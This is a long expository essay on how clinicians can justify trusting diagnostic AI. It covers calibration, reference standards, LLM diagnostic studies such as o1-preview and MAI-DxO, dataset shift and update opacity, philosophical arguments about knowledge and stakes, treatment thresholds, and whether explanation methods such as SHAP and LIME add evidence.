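Some tools report a probability instead of a flag. Such a tool is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 15 in 100 of the women it assigns a 15% risk have cancer. A high AUC doesn't guarantee this. Halving every probability from a calibrated tool would leave the ranking of the women, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but the probabilities would be too low. Calibration isn't enough by itself either. If 1% of the women in a screening programme have cancer, software that gave every woman a 1% risk would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help identify which women have it.

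A tool often loses its calibration when it is used in a new setting. Developers who built the mammogram tool in the clinic could correctly attach "82%" to every flag, but in screening the same flag should carry 15%. A hospital can correct this by re-estimating how scores correspond to probabilities in its own patients, but only once it knows which of them had the disease.

A tool can also be calibrated on average but give every patient the wrong risk. Suppose it gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk and 100 of them turn out to be ill. If 75 of those 100 are among the 500 older patients, the true risk is 15% for the older half and 5% for the younger half.

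Researchers can only correct for groups they have tested in sufficient numbers, and to measure sensitivity they need enough patients in each group who have the disease. Very dense breast tissue, for example, makes tumours harder to see on a mammogram. If one woman in ten has such tissue and 1% of those women have cancer, a study needs to screen about 100,000 women to include 100 cancers in very dense breasts. This is one reason why large studies often provide little evidence about the patients who are hardest to diagnose.

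### When the right answer is an opinion

To count hits and misses, researchers need a *reference standard*, a way of deciding who had the disease. For breast cancer, this is usually a biopsy or, for women who never had one, some years without a diagnosis. Other conditions have no standard this firm. For example, no single laboratory test confirms sepsis, so researchers rely on definitions that committees have agreed on, and two studies of the same model can count different patients as septic.

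The reference standard is often a panel of experts. A tool's measured sensitivity is then its rate of agreement with the panel, and a clinician who relies on the tool is indirectly relying on those experts. If three radiologists call a scan normal and the tool correctly finds a tumour, the study counts the finding as a false positive. It would also count the panel's mistakes as correct answers if the tool had learned to repeat them.

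Tests of language models also require judgement, because somebody has to decide whether a free-text answer matches the reference diagnosis. Researchers measure agreement between graders with kappa (κ), which is 0 if the graders agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), two physicians graded lists of possible diagnoses for emergency patients. They gave the same score in 54% of 911 gradings, with a κ of 0.51, which is usually considered moderate. On another task, grading the tests that a model proposed, agreement was 87% but κ was only 0.26, because nearly all the proposals got top marks and two graders would often have agreed by chance.

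### o1-preview and the emergency patients

That study mainly tested o1-preview, a language model that OpenAI released in September 2024, and most of the experiments used written cases. On 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one 78% of the time, and its first suggestion was correct 52% of the time. These results give a clinician good reason to consider every diagnosis on the list, but much weaker reason to believe the first one.

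The journal had published many of these cases before the model's training data ended in October 2023, so the model might have seen the answers. An earlier version of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), checked for this by comparing older cases with newer ones. The model got 79.8% of the older cases right and 73.5% of the newer ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the percentages imply that only about 34 cases were new, too few to rule out a drop of 20 points. Six other cases avoid this problem because nobody has released them publicly. The model's median score on those was 97%, compared with 74% for physicians using their ordinary resources, but with so few cases the gap narrowly missed statistical significance.

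The largest gap was on five patient-management cases, where the model scored 89% and physicians with ordinary resources scored 34%. The physician allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that this gap cannot be cleanly attributed to the model's superiority. A marking scheme that awards a point for each sensible item favours whoever lists the most, and a busy doctor may leave out what seems obvious. The model had no significant lead over physicians or the older GPT-4 on the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss at triage, where a long list ought to help.

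The emergency experiment is stronger evidence because it used the unedited records of 76 randomly selected patients at a Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess. OpenAI's o1, the successor to o1-preview, and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses from the text available at three moments. The graders did not know which lists came from a machine and could hardly ever tell. They judged whether each list had the exact diagnosis or one very close to it:

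| | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival (triage) | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 82% | 79% | 70% |

The graders' disagreements probably don't explain o1's lead, since they would have blurred the physicians' scores as much as the model's. The sample is small, though. On admission, the model was ahead of the better physician by two patients. At triage, its true rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 77%. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out that the study doesn't analyze where or for whom the model fails. Its errors might be spread evenly or concentrated among, say, elderly patients or people who speak little English.

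On the ladder, the experiment is a careful test on real records from one hospital. It is good evidence that o1 could produce a better list of diagnoses than these two physicians could from the same text. Neither o1 nor the physicians could see how ill a patient looked, as a doctor in the room can. The lists did not affect any patient's treatment. Brodeur and colleagues call the task a proof of concept and note that emergency decisions are often more about where to send a patient and what to do immediately than about naming the disease.

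### MAI-DxO and the simulated work-up

A doctor normally has to find out the facts that a written case supplies. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tried to test this part of the work by turning 304 cases from the same journal into a kind of game. The player, human or machine, starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions or orders tests, each at a price, before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file acts as *gatekeeper* and releases a finding only when the player asks for it.

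Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, makes one language model act as five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to wasteful spending, and the last checks the others' work. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, used alone, fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, running on the same model, asked whether he had swallowed any sanitiser and got the diagnosis right for $795.

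*Science* published the peer-reviewed study in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of the complex cases, while physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. In the 2025 version, the physicians had no such aids and scored 20%, which allowed Microsoft to describe the system as four times as accurate as doctors. Letting doctors look things up, as they do at work, cut the ratio to a little over two. The physicians in the 2025 version were also generalists working alone, on cases a hospital would pass to specialists.

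A subtler weakness of the simulation is that when a player orders a test the original patient never had, the gatekeeper generates a result that fits the case. Nori and colleagues had physicians review 508 of the gatekeeper's responses. The reviewers flagged eight as possibly problematic and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. But real laboratories also produce results that don't fit the case, such as a false positive or a harmless abnormality that misleads everyone. Results generated to agree with the rest of the file may include fewer of these.

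The most important limitation for anyone who wants to rely on such a system is that none of the patients in the 304 cases were healthy or had something trivial, so the researchers could not measure a false positive rate. The score is closer to a sensitivity than to a predictive value. For example, a system might recognise a rare disease in 80% of the patients who have it and wrongly suggest it in 1% of everyone else. If one patient in 10,000 has the disease, the system will be wrong more than 99 times out of 100 when it suggests it. Testing the system on the journal's cases would not reveal this error rate.

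The published study partly addressed the problem with a second set of more typical emergency cases, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. According to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the researchers will next test prospectively how well the tool can triage patients in emergency waiting rooms at Beth Israel Deaconess. The patients will talk to MAI-DxO while doctors assess them independently, which is similar to silent running.

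### Dataset shift

All of this evidence is about the past, and *dataset shift*, a change in patients, equipment or practice, can make a tool's earlier results a poor guide to its present performance. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes three ways this can happen. A hospital may replace its record software, so that the same information reaches the model in a different format. The population may change, for instance when wealthier people move into a poor neighbourhood and bring a different pattern of disease. People's behaviour may also change. If a celebrity announces that they have a rare condition, many more people will ask their doctors about it, and the model will be used on a group of patients unlike any in its training data.

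Finlayson and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the Epic sepsis model's alerts in April 2020 because COVID-19 was setting them off spuriously. The model had been trained on data from wards where bacterial infection was a common cause of fever and fast breathing, and it had not been updated when the pandemic sharply changed the mix of patients being admitted.

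A clinician may be well placed to notice a shift of this kind because she knows there is a pandemic, but she is less likely to hear that a technician has changed a scanner's settings. She then loses her grounds for trusting the tool, and she will not know it unless the hospital keeps comparing the tool's output with patients' outcomes. Even this monitoring is slow for diseases like breast cancer, where a missed case may take years to come to light.

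### Why an update can void earlier evidence

The usual remedy for dataset shift is to retrain the model on newer data, but small changes to the training data, even to its order, can produce large changes in behaviour. Hatherley uses the term *update opacity* for cases in which experts cannot explain why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. Two patients with the same symptoms and history might get different diagnoses because the model was updated between their visits. They might also get different diagnoses on the same day at two hospitals that had each retrained their copy on data from local patients.

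When a radiologist learns that the tool has been updated, she gains an undercutting defeater for her belief that a flag is correct, because the studies that supported the tool tested an earlier version. How much this weakens her grounds depends on what the update changed. A new colour scheme, for example, hardly weakens them.

Hatherley argues that testing the new version does not solve the problem, because patients depend on how well the clinician and the software perform together. Clinicians learn from experience when they can rely on a tool, and an update can make what they have learned false even if it improves the tool on average. Suppose the old version was right about 900 cases out of 1,000 and the new one is right about 920, but 45 of the original 900 are now wrong. Accuracy has risen from 90% to 92%, but a clinician with well-founded trust in the tool will be misled in those 45 cases.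 Engineers can measure this with a *compatibility score*, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Here the score is 855 out of 900, or 95%.

The study by Brodeur and colleagues shows something similar. It compared o1-preview with the older GPT-4 on 70 of the journal cases, and o1-preview did better on 17, equally well on 48 and worse on 5. By the time the study appeared in *Science*, newer models had replaced o1-preview too. The researchers expect these models to do at least as well, and given the trend they are probably right about average performance. But a doctor who had learned where o1-preview was dependable would still have to learn where the newer models are.

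Hatherley gives two reasons why update opacity is a fair complaint about machines, even though human experts also change their minds, sometimes without telling anyone. A colleague can say why her advice has changed, and one altered model may affect a great many decisions at once. The second point is persuasive. The first is weaker, since people's accounts of their own reasons are not always accurate, and a clinician may not need the reason for a change if she knows which cases it affects. A hospital could identify those cases by running both versions silently on the same recent patients and showing its staff where they disagree. This would replace much of the evidence lost in the update, though it would not remove update opacity. Until the comparison is finished, the hospital has to keep using the old version, which dataset shift may already have made worse.

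### Reporting and appraisal standards

Readers can place a study on the ladder only if its authors explain what they did, and four sets of guidelines now cover reporting for most kinds of diagnostic AI study. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test prediction models, such as a sepsis score. STARD-AI (2025) has 40 items for studies of diagnostic accuracy, such as a test of a mammogram reader against biopsies. Its items include the source of the data and the reference standard used. DECIDE-AI (2022) applies to the first small studies in which clinicians use a system on real patients. Its items cover both the users and the software, including how closely users followed the advice, what errors occurred, and whether anyone modified the system during the study.

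These three are standards for reporting, and an honest report of a poor study can satisfy them. PROBAST+AI (2025) is for judging the quality of studies of prediction models. The reader answers questions about the patients, predictors, outcome and analysis, then rates the risk of bias. She separately rates *applicability*, which is whether the patients and setting match the ones she has in mind. A study can do well on the first rating and badly on the second. For example, Wong and colleagues' test of the Epic model is solid evidence about the first version in adults at one American hospital, but almost no evidence about the second version on a children's ward.

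## How high stakes change what a clinician may believe and do

A diagnostic tool can do well in every kind of validation and still leave a doctor without knowledge of her patient's condition. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that this happens when the tool is opaque and a lot is at stake.

### A prediction that breast cancer will return

In their example, an opaque AI system predicts a patient's risk of recurring breast cancer. Her doctor has evidence that the system is reliable, and he believes the prediction. Suppose that it is also correct. He still doesn't know it, according to Schmidt and colleagues, and their argument goes roughly as follows:

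1. The system is opaque, so the doctor cannot follow how it reached its prediction.
2. AI systems sometimes malfunction, and this one could be doing so without anyone noticing.
3. The doctor cannot check whether the prediction is correct.
4. A mistake would be very costly for the patient.
5. So, relative to the doctor's perspective, his belief could easily be false, despite his evidence that the system is reliable.
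6. A person knows something only if, relative to their perspective, their belief could not easily be false.
7. So the doctor does not know his patient's risk. If his belief is true, he is lucky.

Step 6 is a version of the *safety* condition, which many epistemologists accept in some form. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Someone who reads a stopped clock at the moment it happens to be right has a true belief, but she doesn't know the time, because a minute later she would have been wrong. Ordinary safety depends on the facts, whether or not the believer has access to them. If the hospital's copy of the system is sound and well maintained, a malfunction is a remote possibility and the doctor's belief is safe. Schmidt and colleagues' condition, Safety*, is stricter because it depends on what the doctor can tell, and he cannot tell a sound copy from a broken one. Safety*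 would deny knowledge to both radiologists who had the same evidence, including the one whose copy worked. Reliabilism does not require the believer to be able to tell the difference.

The conclusion is about knowledge, not justification, so a reliabilist could accept the argument and still hold that the doctor's belief is justified. The difference matters most for what he tells his patient. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, argues that patients cannot meaningfully consent to a decision if the information they get is presented with unjustified certainty. If the system gives a figure of 30%, the doctor can honestly tell his patient that the software estimated her risk at 30%, but he arguably needs to know that her risk is 30% to state it as a fact.

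Step 5 is the most contentious, because the doctor has evidence that the system works. If he knows that malfunctions are rare, it is not obvious why one should count as an easy possibility from where he stands. One possible defence compares him to someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets. She has overwhelming evidence that she will lose, yet many philosophers deny that she knows it before the draw, since nothing in her evidence distinguishes her ticket from the winning one. Similarly, the doctor's evidence is about the system's predictions in general, and none of it shows that this particular one is sound. But this defence would rule out knowledge from any test with a known error rate, opaque or not. Eva Schmidt, the first author, may not want to use it either. According to a summary on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, she and her co-authors argue in a 2023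 paper that the probabilities courtroom software computes are sometimes more than bare statistical evidence.

Step 3 is partly a matter of degree. *Data over dialogue* (2025) supports it, arguing that opacity undermines clinicians' ability to test a system's outputs against their own knowledge and experience. But an oncologist knows how large the tumour was and whether it had spread to the lymph nodes. He would be suspicious if the system gave a very low risk to a woman with a large tumour and ten affected nodes. He probably wouldn't notice if it gave 20% when the right figure was 35%. Waiting for the outcome wouldn't help much either, since a cancer that returns is compatible with both figures. A flagged mammogram is easier to check, because a biopsy can usually show whether the woman has cancer.

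### Laboratory tests and colleagues

If the argument is sound, it may also imply that doctors lack knowledge they seem to have. A doctor who reads that her patient's potassium is dangerously high usually cannot say in any detail how the analyser measured it. Analysers sometimes go wrong, and the stakes are high because too much potassium can stop the heart. Yet most people would say she knows the potassium level.

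Schmidt and colleagues could reply that step 3 is false in this case. The laboratory regularly runs samples with known values through the analyser and looks for burst blood cells, a common cause of falsely high readings. The doctor can send a second sample or look for changes in the patient's heart tracing. This is a good reply, but it makes the difference between the analyser and AI a matter of quality control, and hospitals could run similar checks on AI. Every morning, they could run the same hundred scans with known diagnoses through the mammogram software, which would soon expose a badly damaged copy. This test would not detect dataset shift, because the scans would stay the same while the patients changed.

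*Epistemic authority and medical AI* describes the stethoscope as an extension of the doctor's hearing, and X-ray machines and MRI scanners as extensions of her sight. With a scanner, the radiologist still has to interpret the picture, and she can often see from it that the machine is faulty. But a doctor given a recurrence risk of 30% can't tell from the number whether the system that produced it is working.

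A colleague's report is harder to distinguish from an AI's output. A radiologist who phones to say that a scan shows a clot is opaque in the relevant sense, because the doctor cannot see how he recognised it. He may also be exhausted, and she may lack the skill to read the scan herself. One possible difference is that a colleague, unlike software, can answer for his report. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, reports a widely accepted view that scientists who depend on work they cannot follow need relationships of trust, which are possible only between agents who can answer for their actions. For Safety*, though, accountability matters only if it makes mistakes less likely or easier to notice. It may help somewhat, because a careful colleague says when he is unsure. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer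 Diagnosis*, an interview study, one radiologist complained that "The software will never say that it doesn't know." This difference does not always hold, however, because some tools report their uncertainty and some colleagues hide theirs.

These comparisons suggest that the argument depends mainly on the lack of any check, and that opacity matters because it rules out one kind of check. Schmidt and colleagues answer three objections and end with practical suggestions for improving doctors' epistemic situation. By their reasoning, a remedy could leave the system opaque if it made malfunctions easier to detect or gave the doctor an independent way to test the prediction.

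### Knowing something until it matters

It isn't obvious why, in step 4, how harmful a mistake would be should affect whether the doctor knows the prediction is true, since it doesn't affect whether the prediction is true. The view that it can affect knowledge is called *pragmatic encroachment*, and philosophers who reject it are called *purists*.

The usual illustration is a pair of bank cases, which *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) applies to computational reliabilism. (This is Michael Schmidt, a different philosopher.) On a Friday, you drive past your bank, see long queues and decide to deposit a cheque the next day, because you remember that the bank opens on Saturdays. If a late deposit would cost you a small fine, it seems natural to say that you know the bank will be open. If a late deposit would be disastrous, you don't seem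 to know this until you check the opening hours, although your memory is the same in both cases.

Suppose an LLM-generated summary of a patient's record states that she has no allergy to penicillin. One doctor reads it while compiling statistics, and another reads it just before prescribing penicillin. The second doctor ought to check the record itself. Defenders of encroachment can argue that this doctor doesn't know that the patient has no allergy, because a doctor who knew could prescribe without checking, and here that would be reckless. The argument is powerful because it rests on the ordinary idea that people can act on what they know. Eva Schmidt proposes in *Reasons, attenuators, and virtue* that encroachment works by weakening the reasons that the evidence provides for a belief. On her account, practical considerations are not themselves reasons against believing.

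Purists reply that the second doctor's duty to check needs no special theory of knowledge. If there is a 1% chance that the summary is wrong, it is worth spending a minute checking the record to avoid a dangerous reaction. The first doctor has the same 1% chance of being wrong, but a mistake would do less harm. Encroachment also has strange consequences. The doctor with the statistics would know that the patient has no allergy, while her colleague, who has read the same words, would not. If they swapped jobs, she would lose that knowledge and her colleague would gain it, though neither had learned anything new about the patient.

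Medicine poses a further difficulty for encroachment because mistakes are often harmful in both directions. Suppose that missing a cancer is terrible and a needless recall is a nuisance. High stakes then make it harder to know that a woman is healthy, but it is unclear whether they should make it harder to know that she is ill. "The stakes" of a case are therefore too crude a measure. One has to consider what the clinician would do based on the belief, and how bad that would be if the belief were false.

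Schmidt and Blatt accept part of this. They propose that the threshold for calling a process reliable, which computational reliabilism leaves open, should rise with the moral stakes. For diagnostic tools it would be high, and it might need to distinguish between false positives and false negatives, and between social groups. The first distinction is essential because, if 1% of women have cancer, software that cleared everyone would be right 99% of the time while missing every cancer. Schmidt and Blatt also think that the person who vouches for the system needs more elaborate reasons when the stakes are higher. They make these proposals conditional on some form of encroachment, which they acknowledge is disputed.

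Purism has a practical advantage in the clinic. A radiologist, a surgeon and a patient may use the same finding for different decisions, and it helps if they can agree on how probable the cancer is before discussing what to do. The idea behind encroachment is still useful for deciding when to stop investigating, since a doctor who regards a diagnosis as settled tends to stop looking for others. But stopping is an action, so purists can also say that stopping requires more evidence when a mistake would be worse. If purists are right, step 4 gives no reason to think that the doctor in the recurrence case lacks knowledge. The argument would then have to work equally well for trivial predictions or fail for grave ones.

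### When a 15% chance is enough

In 1975, the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a formula for how probable a disease has to be before a doctor should act. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease, *B* the benefit of acting if she has it, and *H* the harm of acting if she doesn't. Acting brings a benefit *B* with probability *p* and a harm *H* with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected value compared with doing nothing is

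*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*.

This is positive when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*. Rearranging gives the *treatment threshold*: act when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If a needless recall does one unit of harm and recalling a woman with cancer does nine units of good, the threshold for recall is a 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, chance of cancer. A flagged woman in the screening programme has about a 15% chance, so the radiologist should recall her. Among 100 such women, 15 would gain nine units each and 85 would lose one each, a net gain of 50. Any one of them probably doesn't have cancer, so the radiologist would not be justified in believing that she does, but is still justified in recalling her.

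If a radiologist has already read the scan as normal, however, the chance of cancer on the earlier assumptions falls to just under 4%, which is below the threshold. Recalling this woman would make sense only if finding a cancer were worth more than about 26 needless recalls. Many people would say it is, but someone has to make that judgement, which neither the scan nor the software can settle.

*H* and *B* also depend on the action. Removing a breast harms a healthy woman far more than a second mammogram does, so 15% is far too low to justify surgery. *B* can be small even when the diagnosis is correct. BMJ Future Health (2026) discusses a thyroid nodule that AI has flagged, where a doctor could do harm by accepting or overriding the flag. Many small thyroid cancers would never have made the patient ill, so a correct flag can still lead to an operation that does not help her.

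Given the 10% threshold for recall, the fear of an undetected malfunction may matter little for action. Suppose the radiologist thinks there is a 10% chance that her copy of the software is broken, so that its flags mean nothing, and that a broken copy flags as many scans as a working one. The flagged woman's chance of cancer is then 90% of the way from the base rate of 1% to the original 15%, or about 14%, which still justifies recall. It would fall below the threshold only if the chance of a broken copy were above about 37%. A doubt large enough to rule out knowledge, at least by the standard of Safety*, can therefore leave the right decision unchanged.

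Doubts about the system can change the treatment decision, and they matter most when the probability of disease is already close to the treatment threshold. For example, a toxic treatment might require a 90% probability of disease. If the patient has a 20% chance of having the disease before the test and a positive result raises this to 95%, that is enough to treat. But a 10% chance that the system is broken, and its result uninformative, lowers the probability to 87.5%, which is not enough.

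A clinician who acts on a probability still needs adequate grounds for that probability. If badly calibrated software reports 8% for women whose true risk is 16%, a radiologist who applies the formula correctly will send them home.

### The judgement inside an alarm

Clinicians often see only an alarm, which sounds at a probability someone else has chosen. Philosophers of science discuss such choices in terms of *inductive risk*, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. No finite amount of evidence removes this risk, so anyone who decides that the evidence is sufficient also decides, at least implicitly, how bad each kind of mistake would be.

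If a tool's probabilities are calibrated, the treatment threshold implies that an alarm at 10% is right for someone who thinks *B* is nine times *H*, while an alarm at 50% is right for someone who thinks they are equal. A developer who picks the cut-off with the fewest total errors gives missed cases and false alarms the same weight, perhaps without realising it.

Durán and Jongsma's example of late-onset sepsis in preterm babies shows what is at stake in the choice. Their doctors disagreed about whether to give antibiotics at once or wait for symptoms. *B* is therefore only the benefit of starting treatment earlier, which may be much less than the benefit of treating sepsis at all. Imagine 1,000 preterm babies, of whom 100 will develop sepsis, and a tool with two possible settings:

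| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Babies flagged | 300 | 100 |
| of whom develop sepsis | 90 | 60 |
| of whom do not | 210 | 40 |
| Chance that a flagged baby develops sepsis | 30% | 60% |
| Chance that an unflagged baby does | 1.4% | 4.4% |

If doctors treat every flagged baby, the strict setting spares 170 babies needless antibiotics but delays treatment for 30 babies with sepsis. The strict setting is better only if the benefit of treating one of those 30 early is smaller than the harm of about six needless courses of antibiotics.

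The setting also affects what a doctor may believe. An alarm makes sepsis more likely than not only if it comes from the strict tool, but the absence of an alarm is more reassuring from the sensitive one. A doctor who doesn't know the setting can misread both an alarm and its absence, and she may be following a policy that she would reject if she saw it written down. Physicians in the prostate cancer study had noticed that AI tools tend to favour sensitivity over specificity, and worried about the extra false positives.

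Such judgements can determine which of two tools is better. Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, describes a 2026 study of two cancer-screening algorithms that US regulators had cleared. The algorithm with the better performance metrics was less safe under the most stringent safety requirements. This can happen because a measure such as the AUC summarises performance over all cut-offs, including many no hospital would use. When a tool must miss almost no cancers, the one with the higher AUC may correctly rule out cancer in fewer healthy patients. The study's framework also defines a "Gray Zone" of results that a human must review.

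Developers could show the probability and let clinicians choose the cut-off. In the 1950s, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey similarly proposed that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to others to act on them. In neonatal care, showing the probability would let the doctor and the parents make the most important judgement themselves. But a nurse with a ward full of babies can't watch a changing percentage for each of them, so somebody will have to set an alarm. Values also come in earlier, when developers choose a definition of sepsis for training the model, and a broader definition will tend to raise the probabilities it reports. Sullivan (2022) goes further in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* and argues that the problem of opacity is itself entangled with non-epistemic values. If so, how much a doctor needs to understand about a model depends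 partly on what matters to the people it affects.

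## Whether the clinician needs an explanation of the output

A radiologist may know how often her software is right, and how probable cancer has to be before she recalls a woman, and still want to know why the software flagged this scan. Holm (2023) sets out two views on whether she needs to know in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. On the *Validation View*, the tool need only have met the standards by which medicine judges the safety and reliability of drugs and devices. On the *Explanation View* (also called the Explainability View), she is justified in using an opaque tool's output only if an after-the-fact explanation enables her to understand why the tool produced it.

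Both views concern using an output rather than believing it. Holm defends the Explanation View but grants that validation can give a clinician good reason to think the tool is right, which is close to what computational reliabilists hold. Holm requires explanations because of the ideal of shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient deliberate together using the same information. Where that ideal does not apply, Holm allows that validation may sometimes be enough.

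### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

London's (2019) *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* makes the best-known argument for relying on accuracy. Doctors often do not know what causes a disease or how a treatment works, and London calls decisions that are "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" commonplace in medicine. Doctors still use treatments they do not understand, and rightly, when good trials show that the treatments help. It seems inconsistent, then, to reject an opaque diagnostic tool that has passed equally good tests. Insisting on explanations could also hurt patients, because a hospital that chose a less accurate tool because it was easier to explain would miss more disease and order more needless tests. This last point assumes that explainable tools are less accurate, but Buijsman's (2026) *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*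 cites several studies that looked for such a trade-off and found no clear one.

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of paracetamol. Researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain, but people have trusted it for decades because they trust the trials and the agencies that approve medicines.

The analogy with drugs counts against the view that doctors may never rely on what nobody can explain. But drugs are tested more rigorously than most diagnostic software. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas most validation studies measure only how often the software is right. A drug also stays the same after its trial, while a manufacturer can update its software at any time. And a patient usually knows within hours whether paracetamol has worked, but a missed cancer may go unnoticed for years.

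Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, object that a doctor who prescribes a drug whose mechanism is unexplained can still tell her patient who took part in the trials and how large the effect was, but an AI prediction might depend on a combination of variables, such as education, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy, that makes no sense to anyone. They are comparing the participants in a drug trial with the variables inside the software. A good validation study of the software also describes its participants, so the doctor can give her patient the same kind of information about an AI prediction as about a drug.

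Their stronger point is that some expert can usually explain how an ordinary test works, even if the doctor who orders it cannot. That knowledge helps people predict when the test will go wrong. For example, a biochemist who understands potassium analysers can work out, before it has ever happened, that burst blood cells will produce a false reading.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

The standard example of an accurate model with a hidden flaw is the one, mentioned earlier, that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. The computer scientist Rich Caruana worked on a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the researchers also tried a less accurate method that produced rules people could read. One rule was that asthma *lowers* the risk. Caruana explains in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications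 Such As Health Care* that patients with asthma did better only because they got faster and more aggressive treatment. The researchers had planned to treat low-risk patients as outpatients. They judged the neural networks too risky for real patients and instead used logistic regression, a simpler statistical model.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of patients with asthma die under the usual aggressive treatment and that 20% would die if sent home. If a tool estimates the risk of death at 5%, a doctor who believes it is both justified and correct, as long as she takes it as the risk under the usual treatment. She would be wrong to infer that the patient can safely go home.

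More of the usual testing would not have exposed the problem. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that a model gains accuracy on the test set by learning that asthma lowers the risk. The model had also learned that chest pain and heart disease lower it. Caruana considers it a good model for health insurers, who only need to predict what will happen, but one that needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. External validation would miss the problem wherever doctors take asthma equally seriously. Silent running would miss it too, because the model's output is hidden from clinicians and so doesn't affect treatment.

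A defender of the Validation View can reply that the standards for drugs require a trial in which doctors act on the tool's predictions, and that such a trial could reveal the danger. This is fair, but patients with asthma might die in the trial, and reading one rule revealed the danger without that risk. The trial's average result could also still look good if it included few patients with asthma.

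The case strongly supports having people with medical knowledge inspect what a model has learned before a hospital uses it. It gives less support to attaching an explanation to every output. The researchers found the asthma rule in a different model trained on the same kind of data, not by explaining the neural network's predictions. Even with an explanation such as "low risk: aged 34, normal blood pressure, asthma", a busy doctor might have seen nothing wrong.

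### When an explanation is evidence

An explanation, however interesting or reassuring, is evidence that the output is true only if explanations like it are more common with correct outputs than with incorrect ones. In the screening example, the software flagged 585 of 10,000 women, of whom 90 had cancer, so a flagged woman had a 15% chance of having cancer. Suppose the software also marks an area, and radiologists find that area suspicious in 80% of the flagged women with cancer and 30% of those without. The mark would then look suspicious in 72 women with cancer and about 149 without, so a woman with a suspicious-looking mark would have a 33% chance of cancer. If the mark looked harmless, her chance would be 5%. If radiologists found the marks suspicious equally often in both groups, the chance would stay at 15% whether or not a mark looked suspicious.

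The fullest explanation of an output is the mechanism that produced it, which a clinician can follow when a score adds up five risk factors. Checking the sum shows how the score came about but not whether the weights are right. Understanding the mechanism is mainly useful for finding defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a particular score. If a sepsis score is high because of a fast heartbeat, a nurse who knows the patient has just climbed the stairs has good reason to discount it.

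Developers mostly offer approximate explanations of deep neural networks. Babic and colleagues describe two popular methods. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around one patient, so the formula may be wrong for the next patient. SHAP uses a method from game theory to divide an output among the inputs. Suppose a model gives a sepsis risk of 5% for a patient with neither fever nor a fast heartbeat, 15% with fever alone, 10% with a fast heartbeat alone and 30% with both. Fever adds 10 percentage points if it is counted first and 20 if it is counted second, so its share is the average, 15 points. The heartbeat's share, calculated the same way, is 10 points, and the two shares add up to the whole rise from 5% to 30%. The shares are calculated only from the model's outputs, so they would be the same if the patient's true risk were 3%.

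Heat maps have another problem, which Holm discusses as the *interpretability gap*. A red patch on a lung scan shows where the important pixels were, but not what was important about them. A clinician will tend to assume it was whatever she finds important there, so the map can raise her confidence without adding evidence. Holm replies that text could name the features, and that simplified models can still explain, as the ideal gas law does for real gases. But physicists have tested the gas law and know where it fails, and Holm accepts that explanation methods still have to meet that standard.

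### Reasons written after the fact

Babic and colleagues would rather justify an output than explain it. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which make the act right. An American appeals judge, for example, is interested in normative reasons. She checks the ruling for errors and asks whether the stated reasons are sound, without trying to find out what really moved the trial judge. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

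Their account is mainly ethical, because it requires an acceptable justification of the benefits and harms of using the AI. Such a justification may matter most in allocating donor organs, one of their examples. A diagnosis also has to be true, and the normative reasons for believing it are findings such as a lump or an abnormal blood test. An LLM can list such findings whether or not they affected its output.

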